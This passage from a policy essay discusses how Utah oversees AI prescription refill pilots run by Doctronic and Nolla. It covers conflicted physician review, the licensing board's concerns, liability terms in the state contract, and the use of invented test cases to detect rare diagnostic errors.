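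Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in its first five months. But the sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a good result. Utah's Office of AI Policy has started an independent review. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in several such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This objection is strongest for rare, serious errors, which occasional checks are least likely to find.

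Nolla's contract gives the company a reason to care about errors that the physicians miss. The 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. In Michigan, by contrast, the agency profited from its mistakes for nearly two years. But all parties, including Nolla, must sign any change to its safety protocol, so the state could find it harder to restore prior approval quickly if the samples reveal a problem.

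Testers can look for rare errors before they reach patients by giving the AI invented cases, much as the Houston laboratory plants test prints among real ones. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rash that looks like acne but needs urgent treatment. The first 100 real patients will probably include no such case, but a dermatologist could prepare 300 for a test. If the AI handled all of them safely, its error rate on that condition would probably be below 1%, or fewer than one such error per 100,000 patients overall. The test would not cover dangers the dermatologist had not thought of, so the state still depends on physicians' reviews and patients' complaints to find those.
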